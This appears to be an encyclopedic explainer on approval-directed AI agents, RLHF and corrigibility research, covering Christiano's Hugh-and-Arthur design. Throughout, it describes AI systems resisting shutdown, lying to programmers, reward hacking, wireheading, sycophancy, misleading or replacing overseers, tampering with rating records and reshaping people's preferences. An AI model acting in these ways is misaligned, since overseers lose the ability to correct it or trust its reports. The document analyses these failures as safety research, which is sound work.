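# Approval-directed AI agents and the problem of manipulating the overseer

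## Why anyone would steer an AI by human approval

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that, at each step, takes the action it expects its human overseer (a person or group) would rate highest after considering it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in December 2014 as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their expected outcomes. The main objection is that an agent can get high ratings by deceiving the overseer or changing what the overseer likes, as well as by behaving well.

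The proposal was a response to an older worry that machines would pursue goals their makers had written down slightly wrong. AI companies use a closely related method when they train chatbots partly on human ratings.

### Agents, rewards and horizons

In AI research, an agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat keeping a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature and has two actions, turning the heater on and turning it off. Its reward is a number, 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

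At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy by trial and error, making actions more likely if more reward tends to follow them. After many attempts the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, even though the designer supplied only the reward and nobody gave it that rule.

Rewards arrive over time, so the designer also has to decide how many of them count. The time horizon is the number of steps over which the training adds up reward. In the standard formulation, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

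r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ,

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on up to the horizon. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. With γ at 0, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out, only the reward for the next action matters.

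A long horizon lets an agent learn to accept a poor score now for a better one later, as a chess player gives up a piece to win the game. It also lets the agent learn actions whose only use is to make later scores easier to get.

### Learning the reward from people

The thermostat is an easy case because its owner's goal is a number on a dial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as harder cases. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to make it high when the egg is properly scrambled. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People can sometimes show the robot what to do, but they can hardly demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and an inhuman shape. They can usually still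 tell good movement from bad when they see it.

Their method needed only that ability to recognize. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and said which they preferred. A typical answer took three to five seconds. A neural network, now usually called a reward model, learned to predict the answers. It assigned each clip a total score R and turned the two scores into a probability that the person would prefer the first clip:

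P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusted the scores until these probabilities fitted people's choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning agent tried to maximize the predicted reward, and new clips of its behaviour went back to the contractors.

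The people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Even in this early work, the learned reward could differ from people's judgments, and the agent could exploit the difference. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training, instead of all at the start, prevented this.

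Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. Lambert divides it into three steps. Engineers first train a model to answer questions. People then compare pairs of answers, and the engineers fit a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, the engineers use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. This last step uses predicted human judgments because asking a person about every answer would cost far too much.

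The horizon in this kind of training is usually very short. The language model receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets one score. Its answer doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a fixed collection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early application to chatbots, treats each response as a time step, a full conversation as a trajectory, and the preference model's score as the reward at the end. Engineers can also spread the reward over many turns, which lengthens the horizon. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, has developed alongside it, and according to Lambert, reinforcement learning as a whole takes a growing share of the computation used to train leading models.

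### A goal written down slightly wrong

Besides convenience, Christiano had another reason to propose using human judgement, which concerned agents far more capable than an Atari player. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued that an agent with a mistaken goal has, by default, a reason to stop its programmers from correcting the goal. Three of the four researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI announced the paper on 18 October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), about six weeks before Christiano's proposal.

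Suppose programmers give an agent a utility function U, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, when they meant to give it a different function, U*. The agent chooses whatever it expects to score highest on U. If the programmers notice their mistake and correct it, the agent will pursue U* from then on, and the world will probably contain less of what U measures. Actions that prevent the correction therefore score well on U, and one such action is to persuade the programmers that U was what they wanted all along. This is true even if the agent understands perfectly well that they meant U*, because matching their intentions earns no points under U.

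An obvious remedy is to add a shutdown button and give the agent some utility for obeying it, but Soares and colleagues proved that the amount is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps working and 4 if someone presses the button and it shuts down, with a one in two chance of a press. Its expected score is 7. If lying to the programmers would lower its score for working to 9 but cut the chance of a press to one in ten, its expected score would rise to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent lies. If shutting down is instead worth 20 points, the agent gains by getting the button pressed, if necessary by doing something alarming. Balancing the two payoffs removes the incentive in this small example, but none of the proposals in the paper met all the researchers' requirements for a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction.

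They think penalties for deception are no better. If deceiving the programmers would still benefit the agent, a penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the written definition of deception misses. Making the agent unsure of its goal can also fail. In their example, an agent is told to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers assume they can tell it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

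Uncertainty does help if the agent is already trying to serve a human's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a later result, the off-switch game, in which such an agent accepts shutdown because it does not know exactly what those preferences are. But building an agent that tries to serve a human's preferences is itself an unsolved problem.

Researchers disagree about how general the incentive to resist shutdown is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals. Staying switched on could help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so we can't infer how the agent will behave without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. He is also unconvinced by the experimental evidence. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some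 Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, but Thorstad notes that the task involved no serious harm and that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in a follow-up test of three models.

This is a good reply to the claim that nearly every capable agent must resist being switched off. It is less reassuring to a designer, because respect for human wishes will restrain an agent only if the designer managed to instill it and gave it enough weight. The original worry was that designers would get such things slightly wrong.

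### Rating an action instead of describing a future

Steering an AI by human approval spares the designer from writing down its goal. Specifying a good future in advance requires saying what matters in situations nobody has thought of yet, precisely enough that a capable agent can't find loopholes. With approval, a person only has to rate a proposed action in one situation, and can use everything else they know to do it.

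If an office assistant program's goal is to minimize the space used on the company's disks, deleting the archives serves that goal well. A program that instead chooses the action its overseer would rate highest has reason to leave them alone, because an overseer who saw "delete the archives" on a list of proposals would give it a low rating, even without having written a rule about archives. When the overseer wants this program to stop, stopping is the highest-rated action, and the program has no separate goal of freeing disk space that stopping would hurt.

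Overseers still face the difficulty of judging futures, because they rate an action partly by guessing where it will lead. But their guesses only need to be good enough to rank the available options, which is much easier than giving a complete account of what would make the future go well.

However, an agent that depends on the overseer's opinion will pass up good actions that the overseer cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite the match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game baffled top players, who took it for a blunder and later understood that it was brilliant. AlphaGo could find it because winning at Go has an exact definition. A human overseer rating the move beforehand would probably have marked it down. Most real tasks have no such definition, and an action that baffles every expert may be brilliant or may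 be a way of fooling the scoring. An overseer who cannot tell the difference has some reason to prefer an action they understand.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Approval still reaches the agent or its training as a score, and scores can go wrong in well-known ways. One is reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. A child who earns a coin for every toy put away can hack the reward by tipping the box out and starting again. Machines have been doing the equivalent for decades. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

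An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal, so the reward stays high whatever happens in the world. An employee whose bonus depends on customer ratings would be doing much the same if they got into the survey database and entered top marks. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simple version in a grid world, a simulation on a board of squares, where the reward depended on a camera and the designers wanted the agent to score with only one block. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to obstruct the camera and then score twice.

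Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a government ranks schools by exam results, schools will drill pupils on old papers, and the results will become a worse measure of what the pupils know.

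In RLHF the measure is the reward model's score, and training turns it into a target. Lambert writes that the answers usually improve along with the score for a while, then get worse while the score keeps climbing. He reproduces one experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against the first and used the second as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Such overtraining typically produces long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

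A better reward model would fix some of this by imitating people more closely, but it would not correct the people's own mistakes. An agent that explains its proposals to an overseer can also change what the overseer believes and likes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) identifies this risk in an agent that learns from human corrections, which acquires an incentive to manipulate people into making changes that let the agent score higher. Farquhar and colleagues shorten the horizon by training agents to ignore all later rewards, but they concede that these agents still have an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

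If engineers build an agent to win a person's approval, what stops it from working on the person?

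## What an approval-directed agent is

Christiano described his version of an approval-directed agent in a December 2014 post, which Arbital, a website of technical explanations, hosts as *Approval directed agents*. In the post, a human called Hugh oversees an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

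Suppose a customer asks Arthur for a refund. Arthur thinks there is a 60% chance that Hugh, after some thought, would rate paying it at 0.9 and a 40% chance that he would rate it at 0.2. The expected rating for paying is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If Arthur is sure that Hugh would rate checking with him first at 0.7, Arthur checks, because 0.7 is higher. Hugh doesn't have to rate either option, because Arthur acts on his predictions of Hugh's ratings.

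About a year later, Christiano gave the rule as a formula in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. The agent picks the action a with the highest V(a), a score for how good its operator would judge that action "upon reflection". V scores the agent's possible next actions, whereas a goal-directed agent's utility function U scores outcomes. Christiano wants Hugh to give higher ratings to actions that Hugh expects to have better results, so consequences still count, but only as far as Hugh would foresee them.

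### How good the decisions can be

Christiano claims that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able, because Arthur takes only actions that look good to both. Arthur would pass up a move like AlphaGo's move 37 if Hugh still thought it was a blunder after long study. Arthur would also miss any winning move it didn't think of, even if Hugh would have recognized it.

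Hugh might then wonder why he shouldn't just do the work himself. One reason is that his ratings are imagined and he doesn't have to make them, so he can oversee many agents while he relaxes. The imaginary Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than the real one could, and he can have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions than a chess move, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second and Hugh would endorse each one after long thought, the whole program can play far better than Hugh. So the limit applies to each decision Hugh rates, and many of these decisions together can produce something he could not have produced or even followed.

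There is no matching guarantee that the agent's decisions will be at least as good as Hugh's own. An action can look good to him because he has misjudged it, and an agent that compares many actions by their ratings may well pick such an action.

### What Hugh needs to know

Christiano's follow-up post on Arbital gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond. Suppose a scan makes Arthur 70% confident that the diamond is in box A. An all-knowing Hugh would rate the right box 1 and the other 0, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and takes A. A Hugh who had seen only the scan would also prefer A. Arthur doesn't have the all-knowing Hugh's extra knowledge, so it can't improve his choice.

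Arthur could choose worse if Hugh knew less. If Hugh couldn't read the scan and preferred B because it had a nicer lid, Arthur would take B. Christiano concludes that an overseer who rates actions needs to know everything the agent knows, but doesn't need to know more. People rating whole futures, by contrast, might have to learn more than humanity yet knows and decide what kind of society they want, perhaps for billions of years to come.

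An overseer can easily know everything the agent knows when the agent has one scan, but this is much harder when the agent is doing advanced research. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, imagines an AI system tasked with inventing futuristic nanotechnology. The system considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to stand for an idea that no present-day supervisor would understand, let alone rate.

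Christiano argues that the overseer can be somewhat slower than the agent and can use AI assistants to keep up. In a later post on Arbital, he considers it fine for a person to need a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI system makes in seconds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that he and others also proposed arranging approval-directed agents in a hierarchy to make the ratings of the person at the top more accurate. He considered it a key open question whether such help can explain everything an agent understands.

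### How Hugh should rate

Assuming that Hugh is all-knowing did no harm in the diamond example, but it can do harm when one mistake is far worse than another. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. Hugh rates the action that is actually best 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is best unless the bridge is about to fall, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, and drives across. Arthur would do the same with a bus full of children, because the ratings show only which action was best, not how bad the other would have been.

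One of the two remedies Christiano suggests is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew beforehand. Since Arthur could not rule out a collapse, the detour was the better decision and earns the rating of 1. Crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe.

Alternatively, Hugh can give a very bad rating to crossing a bridge that falls and a small penalty to needless caution. This works only with the right numbers. Suppose he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.95 to a detour. With a 1% chance of collapse, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 from crossing, so it crosses. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hugh would have to rate the detour above 0.99 for Arthur to choose it. If the risk were one in a million, he would have to rate it within a millionth of the top, which no person could do reliably. Letting ratings go far below 0 is more practical. If a collapse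 scores −100, the expected rating for crossing falls to 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies. Both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is weighing, so a good rating again requires Hugh to know what Arthur knows.

Hugh's way of rating actions also determines how much Arthur differs from a goal-directed agent. Farquhar and colleagues, who later developed a training method based on approval of single actions, compare several ways of rating. Overseers can imagine finishing the task themselves and approve an action only if it would help them do so. This is among the safest options, but it also restricts the agent most. At the other extreme, overseers can run the whole sequence of actions in the real environment and rate the actions by the reward it earns. That recreates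 ordinary reinforcement learning, so the agent can again learn to hack the reward.

### Three ways to define approval

Someone has to write code that defines "Hugh's approval" for Arthur. Christiano considers three cases, which differ in what the underlying AI system can understand.

In the easiest case, the system can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The program describes a hypothetical in which the overseer, Hugh, understands the situation and has a few hours to rate how good an action is, from 0 to 1. It estimates the rating he would give each possible action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Replacing Hugh with a stronger overseer only requires a new description. Language models can now answer questions about what rating Hugh would give, but nobody can check their answers because he never actually spends those hours thinking.

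In another case, the system can assign probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The designers then need a mathematical definition of Hugh and of what he would conclude on reflection. Christiano had sketched some definitions but was hesitant about them. In a follow-up, he calls reflection a tricky philosophical problem, because it is unclear how to get from a description of a person to what that person would think if they made no mistakes.

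The hardest case is learning from examples. At each time T, Arthur predicts a quantity approval_T(a) for every action a, takes the action with the highest prediction and records what it observes next. Hugh can rate any action at any time, including actions Arthur didn't take and actions from earlier times. Arthur uses these ratings to improve its predictions. A clever enough Arthur will realize that approval_T(a) is whatever number Hugh will later enter. Christiano nevertheless thought Arthur wouldn't try to manipulate Hugh's judgements, though commenters soon disputed this. Christiano wouldn't have used this version where the stakes were high.

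This version is also the closest to how engineers build AI systems. Christiano came to prefer supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Someone has to do the reflecting to produce those labels, which changes what "upon reflection" can mean. In his follow-up, Christiano expects the reflection to take the form of fairly short interactions, perhaps a week long, between people and existing AI systems. The labels would then record what Hugh can work out in that time rather than the considered judgement of an ideal Hugh.

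### What happens when the design goes wrong

Christiano's main argument for the design is that small mistakes in building it do little damage. He imagines that Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates proposals superficially. The resulting agent would be half-hearted, and people would soon notice. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to conceal the problem.

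This depends on what a careless Hugh tends to like. If his ratings are just noisy, Arthur's work will probably be poor, but not in any consistent way. However, careless people often repeat the same mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes tired overseers who approve quickly and accept any fluent explanation. An agent that takes the highest-rated action for such an overseer will produce fluent explanations, which look like good work. The paper also warns that training on these approvals could create a feedback loop by reinforcing the conditions that weakened people's judgement. Christiano allowed for an exception to graceful failure, in which Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake, but a Hugh who only skims the proposals may approve of such actions by accident.

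In a later Arbital post, Christiano argues more broadly that the approach is robust. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that a user won't approve of an action that kills them. He pictures the right interpretation of human preferences at the centre of a huge crater of good enough interpretations. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do, avoid manipulating them, and eventually reach the centre.

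According to Christiano, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was not persuaded. Yudkowsky objected that a system that predicts people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, adopt a slightly wrong idea of utility, and kill its users because doing so scores highest by that measure. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction about people.

Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a comment. He accepted that actions close to good ones may also be good within the range of things people ordinarily do, but argued that an agent searching for the best-scoring action can leave that range and end up at an extreme nobody foresaw. This is harder to answer because the agent's model of people can be right about almost every action and still lead it to a bad one. If the model badly overrates one action in a million, an agent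 that considers all million will take that one.

The design should also lock in very little. A goal-directed agent could be stuck with a wrong goal, a bad theory of rational choice or bad starting assumptions about the world. An approval-directed agent can change how it reasons, how it makes decisions and even who oversees it, if Hugh would approve.

But the designers still have to choose the first overseer and decide what counts as reflection. Hugh's judgement then governs every later change, so his errors affect those changes too. Arthur can help Hugh hand his role to whoever Hugh would choose, whether that is somebody wiser or a fraud who would talk him into it. This arrangement is probably still better than a fixed wrong goal, because Hugh can learn from mistakes he notices.

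Shutdown seems simple by comparison, because Arthur shuts down whenever Hugh would rate that action highest. Christiano applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's example of an agent that considers taking a user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. The user wouldn't approve, so the agent doesn't do it.

But V concerns what the operator would think on reflection, which may differ from the order they have just given. Christiano accepts that users might make reasonable exceptions in extreme cases where the agent has good information. An agent with a wrong model of Hugh could then ignore a genuine order to stop because it predicts that a more thoughtful Hugh would want it to carry on.

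The 2014 post on Arbital contains a partial remedy. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the top rating to consulting the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what he wants. An agent that expects such ratings will also consult him when it only thinks it knows what he wants. Christiano admits that this doesn't explain how a machine could recognize flaws in its own reasoning. The remedy leaves that problem to the overseer.

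### Approval inside the agent

Even if Arthur chooses its outward actions by approval, it might pursue goals internally. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and it could choose whichever ones would make its prediction accurate. Christiano's alternative is "internal" approval-direction, in which Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would give a high rating to running it.

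He gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimization, using a simple rule that worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" and others "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. In each case, the model would then use A, use B or request more examples from him.

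Christiano thought an agent built entirely from such parts would not exploit Hugh's mistakes. Suppose Hugh overrates any budget that comes with a certain misleading chart. An agent that searches for the highest rating will use the chart if it finds it. An internally approval-directed agent also needs Hugh to approve of the steps that lead to the budget. To find the chart, it might have to search for presentations that Hugh misreads, and Hugh would rate that search badly.

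Hugh can misjudge those steps too. "Find the clearest way to present the budget" sounds harmless, but the search might still produce the misleading chart. Hugh also can't approve every step down to the movement of data inside the computer, because predicting his approval itself requires moving data. At that level the program follows instructions that somebody chose earlier. Christiano notes that the same is true of goal-directed programs.

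Christiano's follow-up describes two ways to organize an agent's internal decisions. In the first, each decision has its own approval function, Vᵢ, which ranks the options for that decision. In the second, the agent makes every internal decision to maximize the V(a) of its final action. He preferred the first, although he saw no serious problem with the second. He also thought designers might end up with the second anyway if their heuristics were too crude to capture the separate functions.

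Engineers usually train neural networks by backpropagation, which works out how each internal number affected the final score and adjusts it to improve that score. Christiano suggests that backpropagation can count as a crude way of relating internal steps to the final result. But no person has considered and approved those steps. A network trained to produce highly rated actions could learn to use the misleading chart without any step that Hugh had a chance to reject.

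### Christiano's doubts and his change of mind

In 2014, Christiano listed three main concerns about approval-directed agents. The first two were whether they could be as useful as goal-directed agents without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether examples were enough to define them. He was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he considered the most important, was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goals inside it. He guessed that this would depend on how AI developed.

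Christiano also worried that if Hugh thought for a very long time, he might come to care less about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. If the designers specified the wrong overseer by mistake, that overseer might approve only of actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, to keep its influence. Christiano thought a failed description of Hugh was unlikely to describe another mind as capable as Hugh's. He made a partial exception for learning from examples, where somebody else might enter false ratings.

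By the time of the follow-up, he had added the concern that an agent that pursues high human ratings has a reason to choose actions whose description alone distorts the reader's judgement. He noted that some safety researchers thought this ruled the approach out.

He also changed his mind about how people could build these agents. In 2014 he doubted that they could be produced by black-box search, in which a computer tries possible agents and keeps those that perform well, without the designers understanding how they work. He thought there would be too little data about approval, and that designers would have little control over the agents' inner workings. He also thought that agents that maximized reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected people for having children without making them reliably maximize their number of children. He considered an intelligence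 built this way worrying but unlikely.

Christiano later withdrew the conclusion in a note added to the post. He now thought that powerful black-box search, including the gradual adjustment that trains neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents. His main priority had become making this work or finding out exactly what prevented it. He didn't answer his earlier objections in the note, and they apply to most leading AI systems today because developers train those systems by gradual adjustment.

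### How the design differs from its neighbours

In an Arbital post, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with two similar designs under the name "act-based agents". An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer given their short-term aims.

Suppose Hugh, a moderately skilled chess player, would tell an assistant to castle. An imitation learner would castle. An approval-directed agent might sacrifice a knight, because Hugh would rate that move higher after studying it for an hour, even though he would never have thought of it. A narrow value learner might work out that Hugh wants to keep his bishop and play the move that best protects it, even if he wouldn't see how the move helps. Christiano thinks these designs share the drawback of having only as much foresight as their user.

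*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a training method in which a model learns from an overseer who has help from copies of the model. Developers can train the model either to imitate the overseer's answers or to produce answers the overseer approves of.

An agent that maximizes total future approval can behave very differently from Arthur. Suppose Hugh, on reflection, would rate honest advice at 0.8 and flattery at 0.3, but flattery would put him in a good mood and raise each of his next ten ratings by 0.1. Flattery lowers the current rating by 0.5 but adds 1.0 to later ratings, so the agent that maximizes the total flatters him. Arthur gives the honest advice because he compares only the ratings for the current action, 0.8 and 0.3.

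Chatbots trained on human ratings also differ from approval-directed agents. Raters usually see an answer after the model has written it, and often judge it quickly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains that in ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback always concerns the action the agent took. An approval-directed agent can learn from feedback about a different action available in the same situation. Farquhar and colleagues' method is closer to approval-direction than ordinary chatbot training is. Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety, describes the method as optimizing each action against a person's sense of whether such actions are generally good.

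A trained chatbot doesn't have to predict anyone's rating before it answers. It may have learned to be helpful, to sound confident, or to estimate what a rater would like and supply it, all of which can earn high scores. Only the last resembles Arthur's procedure, and even then the model may be predicting a hurried rater's first impression.

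## What it means to manipulate the overseer

"Hugh's approval" can refer to three numbers. His considered approval is the rating he would give an action if he were well informed and nobody had manipulated him. His actual approval is the rating he arrives at, mistaken or not. The recorded approval is the number that reaches the agent or its training process, regardless of who or what entered it. This report's three-way division is not standard, though researchers make similar distinctions under other names.

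Suppose Arthur writes a payroll program that underpays part-time staff. Hugh would rate the work 0.2 if he knew this, but Arthur's confident summary leaves out the fault, so Hugh rates it 0.9 and the database records 0.9. Arthur has manipulated Hugh, making Hugh's actual approval higher than his considered approval. Suppose instead that Hugh knows about the fault and rates the work 0.2, but Arthur breaks into the database and changes the rating to 0.9. Hugh's judgement is sound, but it no longer matters because Arthur has seized the rating channel, making the recorded approval higher than Hugh's actual approval.

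Arthur receives 0.9 in both cases, but the two need different defences. Better database security would stop the break-in and would not prevent the misleading summary. Hugh could also discover the break-in by comparing the record with his own opinion. This check would not catch the misleading summary, because his opinion after reading it would match the record.

### Deceiving, reshaping and replacing

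Deceiving an overseer means giving them false beliefs about the work, as Arthur's summary does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because one can manipulate people without making them believe anything false.

Reshaping changes what the overseer likes or values. An assistant might give its user short, cheerful answers for months, until the user loses patience with caveats and becomes easier to please. In January the user would have rated a typical answer 0.5. By December they rate the same answer 0.9, although they know exactly what it contains. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Such a system can't make a user addicted in one step, but it could shift the user gradually if it optimizes over many steps.

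Replacing the overseer means putting someone or something more approving in their place. Arthur might send its requests to Hugh's deputy, who signs whatever reaches her, so that the actual approval is now hers. For replacing or reshaping to create a gap between actual and considered approval, considered approval has to mean that of the overseer as they were before Arthur interfered. Otherwise the new or reshaped overseer's informed opinion would become the standard, and the gap would disappear.

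An agent may not recognize that one source of feedback is worse than another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can ask either an expert or a fool what people want. If its designers mistakenly treat the two as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

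A dispute about replacing people with something easier to satisfy began well before Christiano's proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could not control a very intelligent machine. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines had done. He warned against reducing happiness to a single number such as an average, which might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

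Yudkowsky (2008) used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, asking whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) had already objected to a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk*. He thought it contradictory to imagine a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

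In an email exchange that Hibbard (2006) posted online, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Comparing pixels can show that two pictures differ, but nothing in the pictures determines whether both count as smiles. Suppose the training examples label some human smiles "good" and some frowns, cats and boats "bad". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these examples, and so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces, which never appeared in them. A more intelligent machine can find both rules, but its intelligence doesn't make it choose the one its designers intended.

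Hibbard replied that people broadly agree about what counts as human, and that a machine would learn this consensus if its classifications were reinforced when people agreed with them. In 2004, he had similarly proposed that human agreement shape the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could replace people who agreed.

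In his 2008 post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considered a machine whose idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once powerful enough, it could wire a human face into a permanent smile and copy it. A commenter added that the early smiles would be trivial compared with the later ones, so the machine's main reason for behaving well at first would be to trick its programmers.

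Hibbard's objection partly answers the example of the tiny smiley faces, since a system trained on enough varied examples might exclude them. It doesn't answer the example of the copied human face, which the machine classifies exactly as Hibbard would. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later conceded a different mistake, which was that the machine would reshape people to make them easier to satisfy. He said this admission made the smiley-face argument moot.

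Only some of Yudkowsky's examples strictly count as replacing the overseer. One that does is a copied mind that really judges the work and likes it. A smiley face or a speaker can't judge anything, so a machine that uses one has in effect taken control of the rating channel, which then records a signal without anyone's actual approval.

### Fanatics and yes-men

Reshaping might be easy to detect if it took a lot of work. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explored this idea in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He imagined an agent whose task is to satisfy human preferences and which can also change them. It would look for the preferences that are easiest to satisfy and give people those.

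Suppose the agent can score 10 points by satisfying people who love gardens and 8 by satisfying people who love stamps. It would turn people into garden fanatics. If its designers doubled the points for stamps to 16, it would make stamp fanatics instead. An agent that couldn't change anyone's preferences would behave the same under both scoring systems, giving gardens to people who already loved gardens. Armstrong therefore tentatively proposed testing whether people's final values were sensitive to the details of the agent's scoring. If they were, the agent was probably manipulating people.

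The test fails if the agent turns people into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. A yes-man will accept gardens under one scoring system and stamps under the other. Because the agent has reason to create yes-men under many scoring systems, people's final values no longer reveal the manipulation.

Armstrong mentions drastic ways to make a yes-man (drugs, brain surgery and extreme propaganda) but doesn't estimate how hard it is. A milder version may take little effort, since an agent might only have to tire Hugh out by sending him more requests than he can read properly. A yes-man is also close to the ideal overseer for an approval-directed agent.

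### How this relates to reward tampering

Everitt and Hutter divide reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in how the reward is computed, and reward tampering, which changes the process itself. They describe three types of tampering, depending on what the agent interferes with.

Reward function tampering changes the rule that computes the reward. In Everitt and Hutter's grid world, the designers want an agent to bring diamonds but not rocks to a goal area. By stepping on special squares, the agent can change the settings for how many points each object earns. If it sets both to +1 and delivers one diamond and two rocks, it receives 3 points. Under the intended rule it would receive 1 − 2 = −1. An optimal standard agent changes the settings and collects everything. If the points were an overseer's ratings, changing the settings would be a way to seize the rating channel.

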